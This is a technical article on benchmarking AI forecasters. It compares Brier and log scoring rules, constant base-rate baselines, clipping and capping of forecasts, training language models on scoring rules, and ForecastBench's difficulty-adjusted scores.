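Some published comparisons of Brier scores use the wrong constant forecast. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) tests whether forecasters can predict that training a language model on particular data will cause a particular failure, which happened in about 22% of cases. The paper warns that always predicting "no" is about 78% accurate, and it adds a balanced test set for measuring accuracy. For the Brier score, however, it compares forecasters with a constant forecast of 50%, which scores 0.25. A constant forecast of 22% would score 0.17, so a forecaster that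 scores 0.20 beats the paper's constant without showing any skill.

### Models that see only the question

The earliest results for language models were poor. Li and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Philipp Schoenegger and Peter Park, based on a real forecasting tournament, as evidence that single models without search were close to chance. On a skewed question set, chance performance is much worse than forecasting the base rate. A year later, Karger and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did about as well as the median member of the public in a survey, and significantly worse than superforecasters. These results are out of date, because models are now several generations newer and most serious forecasting systems search the news. By July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute thought the best systems had probably caught up with superforecasters.

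In a September 2026 study, Li and colleagues tested directly whether models beat the base rate. They sampled 3,000 questions from 2021 to 2026, spread over nine subject areas, from a pool of more than 600,000 resolved Polymarket questions. Each model got only the text of the question, with no search or market price, and had to return a probability.

Li and colleagues split the sample by date because a model may remember how older events turned out. One group of questions had resolved by the end of 2024 and the other on or after June 30, 2025, and they left out everything in between. They set a constant forecast for each group, equal to the share of its questions that resolved "yes". They don't publish these shares, but the constant forecast's score of 0.216 on the later group implies a share of about 32% (or 68%, which would be odd for Polymarket), and its score on the earlier group implies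 about 37%.

| Forecaster | Brier score, resolved by end of 2024 | Brier score, resolved since mid-2025 | Improvement over the constant, since mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.211 | 0.183 | 0.033 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.196 | 0.186 | 0.030 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.220 | 0.189 | 0.028 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.211 | 0.192 | 0.024 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.231 | 0.210 | 0.006 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.264 | 0.234 | −0.018 |
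| Constant at the base rate | 0.233 | 0.216 | 0 |

On the later questions, all four Claude models beat a constant forecast of 32% by more than chance would explain, but only by 11% to 15% of the constant's score. Of the two Qwen models, which are open-weight models from 2024, the larger scored about the same as the constant and the smaller scored significantly worse.

Newer versions of Claude did no better than older ones. On the same questions, Opus 4.6 scored 0.009 worse than Opus 4.1, a small but statistically significant difference, and the two Sonnet models scored about the same as each other. Anthropic has since released stronger models, so these results do not settle how well today's models would do without search.

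Remembering outcomes from training seems to have helped surprisingly little. The Claude models beat the constant by roughly 0.013 to 0.037 on the older questions, although they could have read about the outcomes during training. Sonnet 4.6 did no better than the others on the later questions, where it may also have had an advantage. Its training data runs to January 2026, and at least 480 of the 1,152 later questions it answered had resolved before then.

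The results by subject are harder to interpret. Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.126 on weather questions and 0.195 on sports. Li and colleagues conclude that the subject affects a Brier score far more than the choice of Claude model does. However, they do not give the share of "yes" answers for each subject, so we can't tell whether the model is good at forecasting weather. If 15% of the weather questions resolved "yes", a constant forecast of 15% would score about the same. Comparing two models on the same questions is safer, but some subjects have very few questions. In geopolitics, Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.229 on 34 questions.

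The same gap in the data makes the main result less certain. The baseline uses one constant for all nine subjects, so it is easier to beat than a forecaster that knew each subject's base rate. The difference in score between the two would equal the variance of those rates across the questions. If the rates had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the difference would be 0.01, about a third of the Claude models' lead. Eliminating a lead of 0.03 would take a standard deviation of about 17 points, which is unlikely because half the later questions are in a single group labelled "other".

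Li and colleagues also found that the Claude models tended to be wrong about the same questions. The average correlation between two Claude models' squared errors was 0.53 on the older questions and 0.75 on the later ones. They suggest that the models all hedge towards the base rate when they don't know the answer. This is plausible, but surprising events would also make several well-informed forecasters wrong at once. Results on other question sets have been worse. In a 2025 study by Lukas Nel, cited by Li and colleagues, most of the leading models did worse than the base rate on 300 questions from the prediction exchange Kalshi.

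### Forecasters that can search

With search, the lead over the base rate is much larger. Bosse and colleagues had models research each of their 1,499 questions on the web, and then asked for a probability in a separate step. A constant forecast at the base rate scores 0.207 on this set:

| Model giving the forecast | Model doing the research | Brier score | Improvement over the constant |
|---|---|---|---|
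| Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | 0.134 | 0.073 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 0.149 | 0.058 |
| GPT-5 Mini | GPT-5 | 0.155 | 0.052 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.165 | 0.042 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.179 | 0.028 |

Gemini 3 Pro's score is 35% better than the constant forecast's. In Allan Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score, its forecasts have a resolution of 0.085, while Li and colleagues report 0.034 for Opus on their later questions. The two question sets have nearly equal uncertainty terms, so a difference in base rates can't explain the gap. Search probably explains much of it, but the models and questions also differ.

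These forecasters did well despite getting the base rate wrong. Only 29% of the questions resolved "yes", but the models' average forecasts were between 37% and 42%. Lowering all of a model's forecasts by its average error, which was 8 to 13 percentage points, would have improved its Brier score by 0.006 to 0.016. The gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini is only 0.006, so a developer could climb this ranking just by learning how often such questions resolve "yes". PaLM 2, the older Google model, had the opposite bias, towards "no", which helped its score and looked like skill.

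More research also improved the forecasts. For each of 500 randomly chosen questions, Bosse and colleagues had a model write three to five smaller questions, research and forecast those, and use the results in the main forecast. Gemini 3 Pro's Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132. The extra research took place two days after the original, so slightly fresher news may account for some of the gain.

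Kevin Murphy's comparison on ForecastBench is a harder test because its reference forecaster uses more than a single base rate. The reference, which involves no language model, gives the market price on market questions and uses his nine rates on dataset questions. It scored 69.9 overall on the Brier Index. Of the four search systems he compared with it, only his own was significantly better overall, by 3.4 points. Cassi and xAI's Grok 4.20 scored slightly better than the reference and Lightning Rod Labs' Foresight-32B scored slightly worse, but these differences could be due to chance. Grok and Foresight each took part in only one of the two rounds.

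On the dataset questions, all four systems easily beat a constant forecast of 35%, but only Kevin Murphy's system and Grok beat the nine rates by a statistically significant margin (4.5 and 4.7 points). No system did better than chance on share prices. On the market questions, Kevin Murphy's system scored best, but even its 2.3-point lead over the market price was not statistically significant.

Models do much worse on market questions when they aren't given the market price. ForecastBench's organisers test their own baseline models with and without the price, though these models lack the tools of the tournament entries. Dominus found that without the price they typically scored 51.5 on the Brier Index, equivalent to an average Brier score of about 0.235. Answering 50% every time scores 50 on the index. A constant forecast at the base rate would beat the models' score on any set where fewer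 than about 38% of the answers are "yes", and in Kevin Murphy's sample of market questions, 12.5% were.

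## When do the Brier score and the log score rank AI forecasters differently?

Under both the Brier score and the log score, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. But two errors with about the same penalty under the log score can have penalties that differ a hundredfold under the Brier score. The two scores can therefore rank a pair of forecasters in opposite orders when one is too confident and the other too cautious, or when one makes its errors on near-certain events and the other on toss-ups. ForecastBench and Prophet Arena, the benchmark introduced in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), use the Brier score, while Metaculus bases its scores on the log score.

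### What an error costs

Suppose an event has a 1% chance and a forecaster says 0.1%. The forecast is 0.9 percentage points too low, which worsens the expected Brier score by 0.009², or 0.000081. Another forecaster says 59% about a fair coin. That error is ten times as large in percentage points, so it costs a hundred times as much. Under the log score, the two errors cost nearly the same:

| True chance | Forecast | Cost in expected Brier score | Cost in expected log score |
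|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.000081 | 0.014 |
| 1% | 1.9% | 0.000081 | 0.003 |
| 50% | 59% | 0.0081 | 0.016 |

For a small error, the expected cost in log score is roughly:

(*f* − *p*)² / 2*p*(1 − *p*)

For a small forecast error, the expected log penalty is roughly the Brier penalty divided by 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the event's true probability. The log penalty is about twice the Brier penalty for a fair coin and about 50 times the Brier penalty for a 1% event. If the forecast for the 1% event is 0.1%, the ratio rises to about 170, because the formula is accurate only for small errors and this forecast is too low by a factor of ten.

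The direction of the error also matters under the log score. If the true chance is 1%, forecasts of 0.1% and 1.9% increase the expected Brier penalty equally, but 0.1% increases the expected log penalty five times as much as 1.9% does. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (Machete, 2011) proves that when two forecasts miss the true chance by the same amount in opposite directions, the one closer to 50% always gets the better expected log score, except that they tie when the true chance is exactly 50%.

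*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes choosing a score as judging how much probabilities differ. Choosing the Brier score in effect means treating 1% and 0.1% as very similar forecasts.

### A reversal on 100 questions

Take 100 questions, of which five resolve "yes". One forecaster answers 1% every time and another answers 12%. Here are their scores, with the totals split by how the questions resolved:

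| | Always 1% | Always 12% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier total on the 5 "yes" questions | 4.90 | 3.87 |
| Brier total on the 95 "no" questions | 0.01 | 1.37 |
| **Average Brier score (lower is better)** | **0.049** | **0.052** |
| Log total on the 5 "yes" questions | −23.03 | −10.60 |
| Log total on the 95 "no" questions | −0.95 | −12.14 |
| **Average log score (closer to 0 is better)** | **−0.240** | **−0.227** |

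The 1% forecast is four percentage points below the base rate and the 12% forecast is seven points above it, so 1% gets the better Brier score. But 1% is too low by a factor of five, while 12% is too high by a factor of only 2.4, and 12% gets the better log score. The two scores disagree only when there are five or six "yes" answers. With four or fewer, 1% wins under both scores, and with seven or more, 12% does.

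Jewson (2004), in *The problem with the Brier score*, uses a starker example to argue that meteorologists should stop using the Brier score. If an event happens one time in ten, always answering 0% gets a better Brier score (0.10) than always answering 25% (0.1125). Jewson calls the 0% forecast a disaster, because it rules out something that happens fairly often, and the 25% forecast "not so bad". Jewson admits that the argument rests on intuition. An honest forecast of 10% would still beat both forecasts under either the Brier score or the log score.

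The same thing happens at much lower probabilities. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, point out that a forecast of 0% has a better expected Brier score than any forecast more than twice the true chance. They use a true chance of 0.1%, similar to the estimated risk of a large earthquake near L'Aquila, Italy, in the days before one struck. In that case 0% would score better than 0.21%, though 0.21% is surely more useful to someone deciding whether to warn the town. They conclude that the score should fit the task, and suggest the log score where overconfidence could put lives at risk and the Brier score where it is less dangerous.

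When every question has the same true chance, the two scores can rank two forecasts differently only if one is above that chance and the other is below it. If both are too high, or both too low, the closer one has the better expected score under either rule. Suppose one forecaster gives 95% and another gives 62% to events with an 80% chance. The first is off by 15 points and the second by 18, so the first has the better expected Brier score. But the first has the worse expected log score, because its expected log loss is 0.140 above the minimum, compared with 0.076 for the second.

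The evidence from real forecasts is mixed. Machete cites a 2007 comparison by Bickel in which the rules ranked competing forecasts differently, and a 2011 study of UK inflation forecasts in which they ranked two sets of forecasts similarly.

### Rare events against coin tosses

On a set with several kinds of question, the two scores can rank forecasters differently even if their forecasts aren't on opposite sides of the true probability. Suppose half the questions are coin tosses and half are about events with a 1% chance. One forecaster is right about the coins but gives the rare events 0.01%. The other is right about the rare events but gives every coin 59%. The first forecaster's errors worsen its Brier score by 0.0001 per rare question on average, and the second's worsen its score by 0.0081 per coin toss, so the first ranks higher. In log score, the same errors worsen their results by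 0.036 and 0.016, so the second ranks higher.

Skill also earns different amounts. On the mixed set from Paleka and colleagues, half coin tosses and half events with a 5% chance, the log score nearly closes the gap between perfect foresight on the rare events and a moderate gain on the coin tosses:

| Improvement | Gain in average Brier score | Gain in average log score |
|---|---|---|
| Foresee every rare event perfectly | 0.024 | 0.099 |
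| Improve on coin tosses from a Brier score of 0.25 to 0.15 | 0.050 | 0.108 |

The last log figure assumes calibrated forecasts of about 82% and 18%. The gain on the coin tosses is worth twice as much under the Brier score but only 9% more under the log score.

Paleka and colleagues go further and argue that no amount of skill on very rare events can make up for failing to tell 40% events from 60% events. That depends on how rare the events are. Telling 40% from 60% improves the Brier score on those questions by 0.01, from 0.25 to 0.24. Perfect foresight improves it by 0.0475 per question on 5% events, and by less than 0.01 only on events with a chance of about 1% or less. On 0.5% events, the improvement is 0.005, half as much as from telling 40% from 60%. Under the log score, the order reverses, and perfect foresight on the 0.5% events improves the score by 0.031, compared with 0.020 for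 telling 40% from 60%.

### The case for the log score

Metaculus gives this sensitivity as its reason for using log scores. One of its main goals is to forecast consequential events with probabilities below 10% or above 90%, where it considers the log score more sensitive. (It adds that log scores are "pretty cool".)

There is also a statistical argument for the log score. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) explains that if the questions are independent, a forecaster's log scores add up to the logarithm of the probability it assigned to everything that happened. In the example with 100 questions, the forecaster that always said 12% gave the actual run of answers about 3.4 times the probability that the 1% forecaster did. Jewson recommends the log score for this reason. But benchmark questions, such as those about French weather stations, are often not independent,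 and the sum then overstates how much evidence there is.

Some results suggest that a score with little sensitivity to extremes can hide failures in AI forecasters. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) compared models on yes/no and numeric questions about the same simulated worlds. More capable models forecast better on the yes/no questions (a correlation of 0.45 across 27 models) but worse on the numeric questions at long horizons (−0.42). The numeric score was the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up the Brier score over every possible threshold. When the researchers converted numeric forecasts into yes/no forecasts at one threshold and used the Brier score, the more capable models again scored better.

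The models failed at forecasting unusually high outcomes, and a question about a single threshold mostly misses that failure. This is a good reason to ask about several thresholds but a weak one for using the log score, which would miss errors beyond a single threshold just as the Brier score does.

### One confident miss

The main objection to the log score is that one bad forecast can decide a ranking. Metaculus gives the example of raising a forecast from 99% to 99.9%. The log score improves by 0.009 if the event happens and worsens by 2.3 if it doesn't, so one mistake cancels the gains from about 254 successes.

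The Brier score is almost as lopsided, since one mistake cancels about 181 successes. But the two scores differ in how large the penalty is relative to ordinary questions. A forecaster who knows nothing about a question and says 50% gets a log score of −0.69 and a Brier score of 0.25. The extra loss from a mistake is 2.3 in log score, which is more than three times the loss from the 50% forecast. In Brier score it is 0.018, or 7% of that loss.

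On Metaculus, the worst possible score on a yes/no question is −897 on the Baseline scale and −691 on the Peer scale, which compares a forecaster's log score with the others'. A forecaster gets −691 only by being as wrong as the rules allow while everyone else is nearly certain of the right answer. In the spring 2026 bot tournament, according to Metaculus, the winner averaged about 19 peer points per question, so a miss of that size would have cancelled the gains from about 36 questions. It would also have exceeded the 449-point gap between the first and third bots.

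Actual accidents are usually smaller. Metaculus reports that the maker of nostreambot, an open-source bot, traced an 80-point loss on one question to a mix-up over units.

Large margins also affect comparisons with people. In spring 2026, a team of professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots on 64% of the questions they shared. But many of the bots' wins were by larger margins, and the professionals' average lead was only 1.25 points, well within the noise.

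One remedy is to report the worst misses separately. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) reports the Brier score, the average log loss, and the average log loss over the worst 10% of cases, because an overall average can hide a catastrophic miss. This shows whether a forecaster with a poor log score was mediocre on most questions or did badly on just a few.

### Wrong answers in the key

A confident forecast may be scored as a miss because the benchmark resolved the question incorrectly. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1% to 5% for one automated method of resolving questions, and note that Polymarket has repeatedly settled questions wrongly or controversially.

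If a benchmark records the wrong outcome for 2% of its questions, an event with a 0.1% chance resolves "yes" about 2.1% of the time. Forecasting the true 0.1% instead of 2.1% worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.0004, but it worsens the expected log score by 0.044. That log penalty is more than two and a half times the penalty for forecasting a 59% chance of heads for a fair coin.

Paleka and colleagues calculate how much caution pays in a simple case. They assume that the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100% and that the benchmark flips a share *η* of the answers at random. A forecaster that reports every true probability has an expected log score of −(0.5 + *η*). A forecaster that instead "clamps" its answers, never going below *t* or above 1 − *t*, does best with:

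*t* = 2*η* / (1 + 2*η*)

If 2% of the answers are wrong, the best limits for clamping forecasts are about 3.8% and 96.2%. Clamping improves the expected log score only from −0.5200 to −0.5192, because few of these questions have extreme probabilities. The gain can be much larger on a skewed question set, where many events have a probability near zero.

### Clipping and capping

To keep log scores finite, organisers usually clip forecasts, replacing any forecast outside certain limits with the nearest limit. With Metaculus's limits of 0.1% and 99.9%, the maximum penalty for a forecast is 6.9. Each tenfold reduction in the lower limit adds 2.3 to that maximum.

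The limits can determine which forecaster ranks higher. Suppose two forecasters answer 100 questions, five of which resolve "yes". The bold one gives 90% to four of those five and 0% to the other 96 questions, including the fifth "yes". The cautious one gives 60% to the same four and 3% to the other 96.

| Lowest forecast allowed | Bold forecaster's log score | Cautious forecaster's log score | Better log score |
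|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | −∞ | −0.084 | Cautious |
| 0.01% | −0.096 | −0.084 | Cautious |
| 0.1% | −0.074 | −0.084 | Bold |
| 1% | −0.060 | −0.084 | Bold |

The forecasters are the same in every row, and only the clipping limits change. The bold forecaster has the better log score with Metaculus's limits, but the worse one with limits ten times closer to certainty. Its Brier score is better whatever the limits, at 0.010 against 0.017. A log score is therefore hard to interpret unless the organisers publish their clipping limits. Clipping also protects developers who never thought about extreme forecasts, because it makes their worst answers less extreme.

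Bot makers can cap their own forecasts more tightly than the rules require. Suppose a bot raises all its 0.1% forecasts to 1%. If 0.1% was right, this lowers its expected log score by 0.007 per question. If those events really happen 1% of the time, it raises the expected score by 0.014. The cap makes no difference to the average score when about one in 255 of the events happens, so a bot does better without the cap only if its most confident forecasts are extremely reliable.

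The survey evidence on capping is less clear than the arithmetic. When Metaculus surveyed bot makers in its fall 2025 tournament, 38% of the winners said they capped forecasts, although the FutureEval page says that most winners do. Among the winners, capping correlated with higher scores (0.48, *p* = 0.005) and was more common in the top 15 (47%) than in the bottom half (29%). Metaculus suggests that capping limits the damage when a bot misreads a question or relies on stale news, because one such error at very high confidence can wipe out a season's gains.

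The pattern did not recur a season later. In Metaculus' *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best Spring 2026 Survey*, capping had almost no correlation with scores across 41 bots (−0.03). The two results are not directly comparable, since the fall correlation covers only winners and the spring one covers any bot that answered at least 100 questions. But capping had the strongest correlation of many features among the fall winners, and the strongest of many correlations is often partly due to chance. Bots that pushed their forecasts towards 0% or 100% tended to score worse in spring (−0.30), as expected under the log score, but this could also be chance.

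### Training a model on each score

Developers can also use a scoring rule as a training signal. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the same open-weight model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, under five rules. They used 8,041 yes/no questions about news events between July 2024 and January 2026, and held out 965 for testing. The model read summaries of news published before a cutoff date, reasoned about the question and gave a probability.

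During training, the model answered each question eight times. The researchers graded each answer with the scoring rule, and training made answers that scored better than the average of the eight more likely. They kept the data, number of training steps and settings the same, and clipped forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%.

The researchers used five strictly proper rules: the log score, the Brier score, the spherical score, and two rules from the beta family. Beta(2,8) gives more weight to errors at low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) to errors near 50%. About 28.5% of the test questions resolved "yes", so a constant forecast at the base rate would get a Brier score of 0.204 and a log score of −0.598.

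| Training rule | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (closer to 0 is better) | Calibration error (lower is better) | Average length of answer, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.1653 | −0.513 | 0.043 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | −0.519 | 0.057 | 1,089 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | −0.522 | 0.045 | 790 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | −0.527 | 0.054 | 363 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | −0.554 | 0.095 | 2,692 |
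| No training | 0.1861 | −0.559 | 0.110 | 663 |

All five trained models had significantly better Brier scores than the original. The Brier and log scores rank the six models identically, except that the top two swap places. Those two differ by only 0.0005 in Brier score, which is weak evidence that each model does better on the score it was trained on. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the log and Brier training with three random seeds each, the log-trained models did better on average under both scores (0.1651 against 0.1662 in Brier score, and −0.513 against −0.524 in log score).

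The two scores differ more clearly for the model trained on Beta(8,8), a scoring rule that puts little weight on errors far from 50%. Compared with no training, this model achieved 61% of the best improvement in Brier score but only 11% of the best improvement in log score.

Turtel and colleagues used a statistical model to split each improvement from training into reduced bias, more information about the outcomes, and less random noise. Brier training added more information than log training, while log training did more to reduce bias and noise. Unlike the difference in Brier score, this pattern held in the runs with three seeds. The log-trained models were also better calibrated in those runs, with an average calibration error of 0.043, compared with 0.066 for the Brier-trained models.

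All five rules give their best expected score to the same honest forecast, so the differences must come from how the model moves toward that forecast in a limited number of training steps. If an event happens, the log score for an answer of 2% is 2.3 worse than for 20%, while the score for 50% is 0.18 worse than for 60%. The first gap is about 13 times the second under the log score but less than four times under the Brier score, so confident misses should have less influence on what the model learns under the Brier score.

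Developers can reduce noise more cheaply by asking a model several times and combining the answers, as 86% of the winning bot makers did in fall 2025. Turtel and colleagues took the median of five answers from each model in the main comparison. The Brier-trained model then came first under both scores, with a Brier score of 0.161 and a log score of −0.503, against 0.163 and −0.505 for the log-trained model. A developer who plans to combine answers might do better training on the Brier score, even for a tournament that uses log scores, though a gap this small from a single training run is weak evidence.

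## How can forecasters who answered different questions be compared?

To compare forecasters who answered different questions, benchmark organisers have to estimate how hard each question was and adjust the scores for it. They can estimate difficulty from other forecasters who answered both sets of questions, or from a market price. ForecastBench uses both methods, and its comparison of AI systems with superforecasters depends entirely on them, because the superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024 and today's leading systems answered different questions.

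### Why raw averages fail

New models come out every few months, and a benchmark limited to future events can't test them on last year's questions. The scores of two models tested at different times therefore reflect differences in their questions as well as their skill, and the questions matter far more. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) breaks down the variance in Brier scores for a panel of models that all answered the same questions. The question accounted for 85.2% of the variance and the model for 0.5%. At those proportions, two models would each need about 200 questions, with no overlap, before chance variation in their average scores shrank to the size of a typical difference in skill. This estimate assumes that both sets of questions come from the same pool, which may not be true of questions from different months.

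Forecasters who choose their own questions can improve their average Brier score by skipping uncertain ones. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves that a forecaster with an average of 0.09 will, in expectation, worsen it by answering any question with a true probability between 10% and 90%, even if they know the exact probability. A forecast between 30% and 70% worsens it whatever happens, because even the better outcome gives a score above 0.3², or 0.09. ForecastBench prevents this by requiring forecasts on 95% of the questions and filling in the rest at 50%, but that doesn't help compare models tested in different months.

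Researchers who study human forecasters often correct for a question's difficulty by comparing each forecast with others on the same question. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) subtracts the mean Brier score of everyone who answered the question, then divides by the standard deviation. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) subtracts the score of the crowd's median forecast, calculated from the 11 preceding forecasts by different people. Both corrections work as long as the crowd's skill stays about the same. On an AI benchmark the crowd keeps improving, so a forecaster whose skill never changed would seem to get worse.

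### The two-way fixed-effects model

A two-way fixed-effects model avoids this by estimating the forecasters' skill and the questions' difficulty together:

Score = forecaster effect + question effect + error

Take three forecasters and two groups of questions, with average Brier scores in each cell:

| Forecaster | Easy questions | Hard questions | Raw average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.04 | none answered | 0.04 |
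| B | none answered | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| C | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.13 |

Forecasters A and B answered no questions in common, but each shares some with C. C scored 0.14 higher (worse) on the hard questions than on the easy ones. A beat C by 0.02 on the easy questions, and B beat C by 0.04 on the hard ones. B is therefore 0.02 better than A, although B's raw average is four times as high.

The model can only determine differences between forecasters and differences between questions, because adding 0.1 to every forecaster effect and subtracting 0.1 from every question effect would fit the scores just as well. The usual fix is to require the question effects to average zero. The effects are then −0.07 for the easy questions and +0.07 for the hard ones, and 0.11 for forecaster A, 0.09 for B and 0.13 for C. Each score in the table is the sum of a forecaster effect and a question effect, so B's 0.16 is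 0.09 + 0.07.

The fit is perfect here because there are only four scores. With more data, the model usually can't match every score exactly, so it picks the effects that minimize the sum of squared errors. Suppose a fourth forecaster, D, scored 0.05 on the easy questions and 0.13 on the hard ones, a gap of only 0.08. The model now averages the gaps from C and D and gets 0.11. On that estimate A would have scored 0.15 on the hard questions, slightly better than B's 0.16, so A moves ahead of B even though neither made a new forecast. A ranks ahead of B whenever the estimated gap in difficulty is below 0.12, and that estimate depends entirely on other forecasters' scores.

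### How ForecastBench calculates its scores

ForecastBench originally ranked forecasters by raw Brier score, which was fair while humans and models all answered the same questions. It now starts from the same Brier score and adjusts it. Kevin Murphy writes the adjustment for one question as:

Adjusted score = Brier score − question's difficulty + average difficulty

The last term is the same for everyone. It only brings the result back to roughly the usual Brier scale.

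The difficulty of a dataset question is estimated as its question effect in a two-way fixed-effects model fitted to all forecasters' scores. AI models are excluded from this estimation once more than a year has passed since their training data ended.

On the tournament leaderboard, which allows search and other tools, a market question's difficulty is the Brier score of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. If the price was 80% and the question resolved "no", the market's Brier score is 0.64, so the question counts as very hard. A forecaster who said 70% gets 0.49, which is 0.15 better than the market, and one who said 90% gets 0.81, which is 0.17 worse. This measure of difficulty partly reflects how surprising the outcome was, and it can't be calculated until the question resolves.

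On its baseline leaderboard for models without tools, ForecastBench uses fixed effects for market questions too. The institute told Dominus that the latest market price is a reasonable standard for systems that can search but not for models that can't. It plans to retire the baseline leaderboard.

The choice between the two methods matters only because forecasters answered different questions. If everyone answers the same set, subtracting the market's score shifts every average by the same amount and does not change the ranking. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from the company Vaticinus Research, also shows that subtracting the market's score before fitting a fixed-effects model makes no difference, because the question effects absorb it. ForecastBench's tournament board does not use such a model for market questions, so a poor market price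 on some of them directly affects the scores.

The benchmark then averages the adjusted scores for each half and gives the halves equal weight. For the superforecasters, 57 resolved market questions count as much as 521 resolved dataset questions, so each market question has about nine times the weight. A new model appears on the tournament board only after 50 days, when the market rankings are still somewhat unstable. According to Dominus, the institute found that about 70% of the forecasters in the top quarter at that point stay there.

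Kevin Murphy notes that adjusting for question difficulty doesn't affect whether a score is proper. A forecaster can't change the market's score, so it still does best by reporting its honest probability. Under fixed effects, a forecaster's own score affects the difficulty estimate, but only slightly when there are many forecasters.

### How well the adjustment recovers the right order

Kučinskas, Bastani and Karger tested the adjusted score in simulations, where the forecasters' true order is known. In some scenarios they drew questions whose difficulty for the market was unusually different from their difficulty for the forecasters, and in others questions where the two were close. Dominus reports the rank correlation between the true order and the order under each score, where 1 is a perfect match. The last column below converts each correlation to a typical (root-mean-square) error in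 a forecaster's rank on a leaderboard of 100.

| Score | Rank correlation with the true order | Typical error in rank, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty-adjusted Brier score | 0.91 | 12 places |
| Peer score | 0.81 | 18 places |
| Brier skill score (absolute) | 0.78 | 19 places |
| Raw Brier score | 0.64 | 24 places |

The adjustment roughly halves the error of the raw Brier score, which is a strong argument for using it. But an error of 12 places is still large when the dispute is about the top few ranks. The correlation across the whole field can also be high even if a systematic error affects only one unusual entrant, such as a group of humans who took part once.

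### Does a hard question add the same amount to everyone's score?

The fixed-effects model assumes that a hard question adds the same amount to every forecaster's expected score. In the small example, the same four scores would give the opposite ranking of A and B if difficulty multiplied scores instead. C scored 3.3 times as high on the hard questions as on the easy ones. If the same ratio held for A, A would have scored 0.13 on the hard questions and would rank above B, who scored 0.16.

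Dominus tested additivity on 423,396 resolved market forecasts from ForecastBench and found that it does not hold. When the market's Brier score on a question was 0.30 higher, the average forecaster's was only about 0.20 higher. Subtracting the full 0.30 therefore overcorrects for difficulty and favors forecasters who answered harder questions.

A second check, which does not use the outcomes, gave the same pattern. Dominus grouped the questions by how close the market price was to 50%. The average forecaster did best relative to the market on the most uncertain questions. The difference between the most and least uncertain groups was 0.035 in Brier score, twice the superforecasters' lead over the market price. Among the 90 strongest entries, the difference was 0.013.

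This doesn't seem to have distorted the comparison with humans. Compared with the whole pool, the superforecasters had more questions with middling prices and fewer near-certain ones, but the effects of these two differences nearly cancelled. When Dominus reweighted the questions to match, the humans' adjusted score improved by only 0.0006. But the correction applies to market questions and doesn't test additivity on the dataset half, where the difficulty estimates come from the forecasters themselves.

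### Chains of models

GPT-4.5, the top AI system when the institute introduced the adjusted score in October 2025, answered none of the same questions as the superforecasters. Bastani and colleagues say that its performance relative to them was "fully extrapolated through intermediate models". On dataset questions, a chain of shared questions makes such a comparison possible. Some models answered the same questions as the humans in 2024 and later shared other questions with newer models, which in turn shared questions with even newer models.

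Each link in a chain of comparisons adds error. If the skill difference across one link has a standard error of 0.01 and the errors are independent, three links have a combined standard error of about 0.017. For comparison, superforecasters led GPT-4.5 by 0.020 at the time (0.081 against 0.101). ForecastBench has many models at each link, which reduces the error, but the models all answered the same questions and tend to miss the same surprises, so averaging across them reduces the error less than it would if their errors were independent.

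A chain can also be biased. The fixed-effects model assumes each forecaster's skill is constant, but a language model's knowledge becomes outdated after training ends. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of analyses by Metaculus, cites a benchmark called Daily Oracle on which accuracy on true/false questions fell by 21.5% over four years as the models' training data aged. If the linking models get worse, later questions look harder than they are, and new models get too much credit for answering them.

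If ageing added 0.005 a year to the linking models' Brier scores, the newest models would gain 0.01 on the superforecasters over a two-year chain without being any better. Dropping models after a year limits how outdated each one gets, but their replacements age too, so the errors can still add up along the chain. The effect may be small on ForecastBench because the prompts for dataset questions include a recent value of the series. For example, a model can see last month's count of protests in Sri Lanka even if its knowledge of the country is out of date.

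No chain is needed for the market half, because every forecaster is measured against the market price. The procedure instead assumes that prices were as hard to beat in July 2024 as they are now. If markets have become more accurate since then, it rates new systems too low, and if they have become less accurate, too high.

New systems can also answer the same questions as earlier forecasters, if they are restricted to information from before the forecast date. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) does this with an archive that agents can search. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) tested a search-based system on several question sets, including the ForecastBench questions from July 2024. On those, the system's Brier score was 0.108 and the superforecasters' was 0.111, a comparison that needs no adjustment for difficulty.

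In a backtest, search results can leak the answers. *AIA Forecaster* reports that 1.65% of its search results contained leaked information. A system may read dozens of results for a question, and a single leaked answer helps more than any amount of skill. It would take very few leaked answers to move the score by 0.003, the size of the gap. *AI forecasting in 2026* considers this result the best of the backtested claims of parity, but not conclusive. The system also did well in a live test against market prices, with a Brier score of 0.100, but on only 64 questions.

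### The Brier Index

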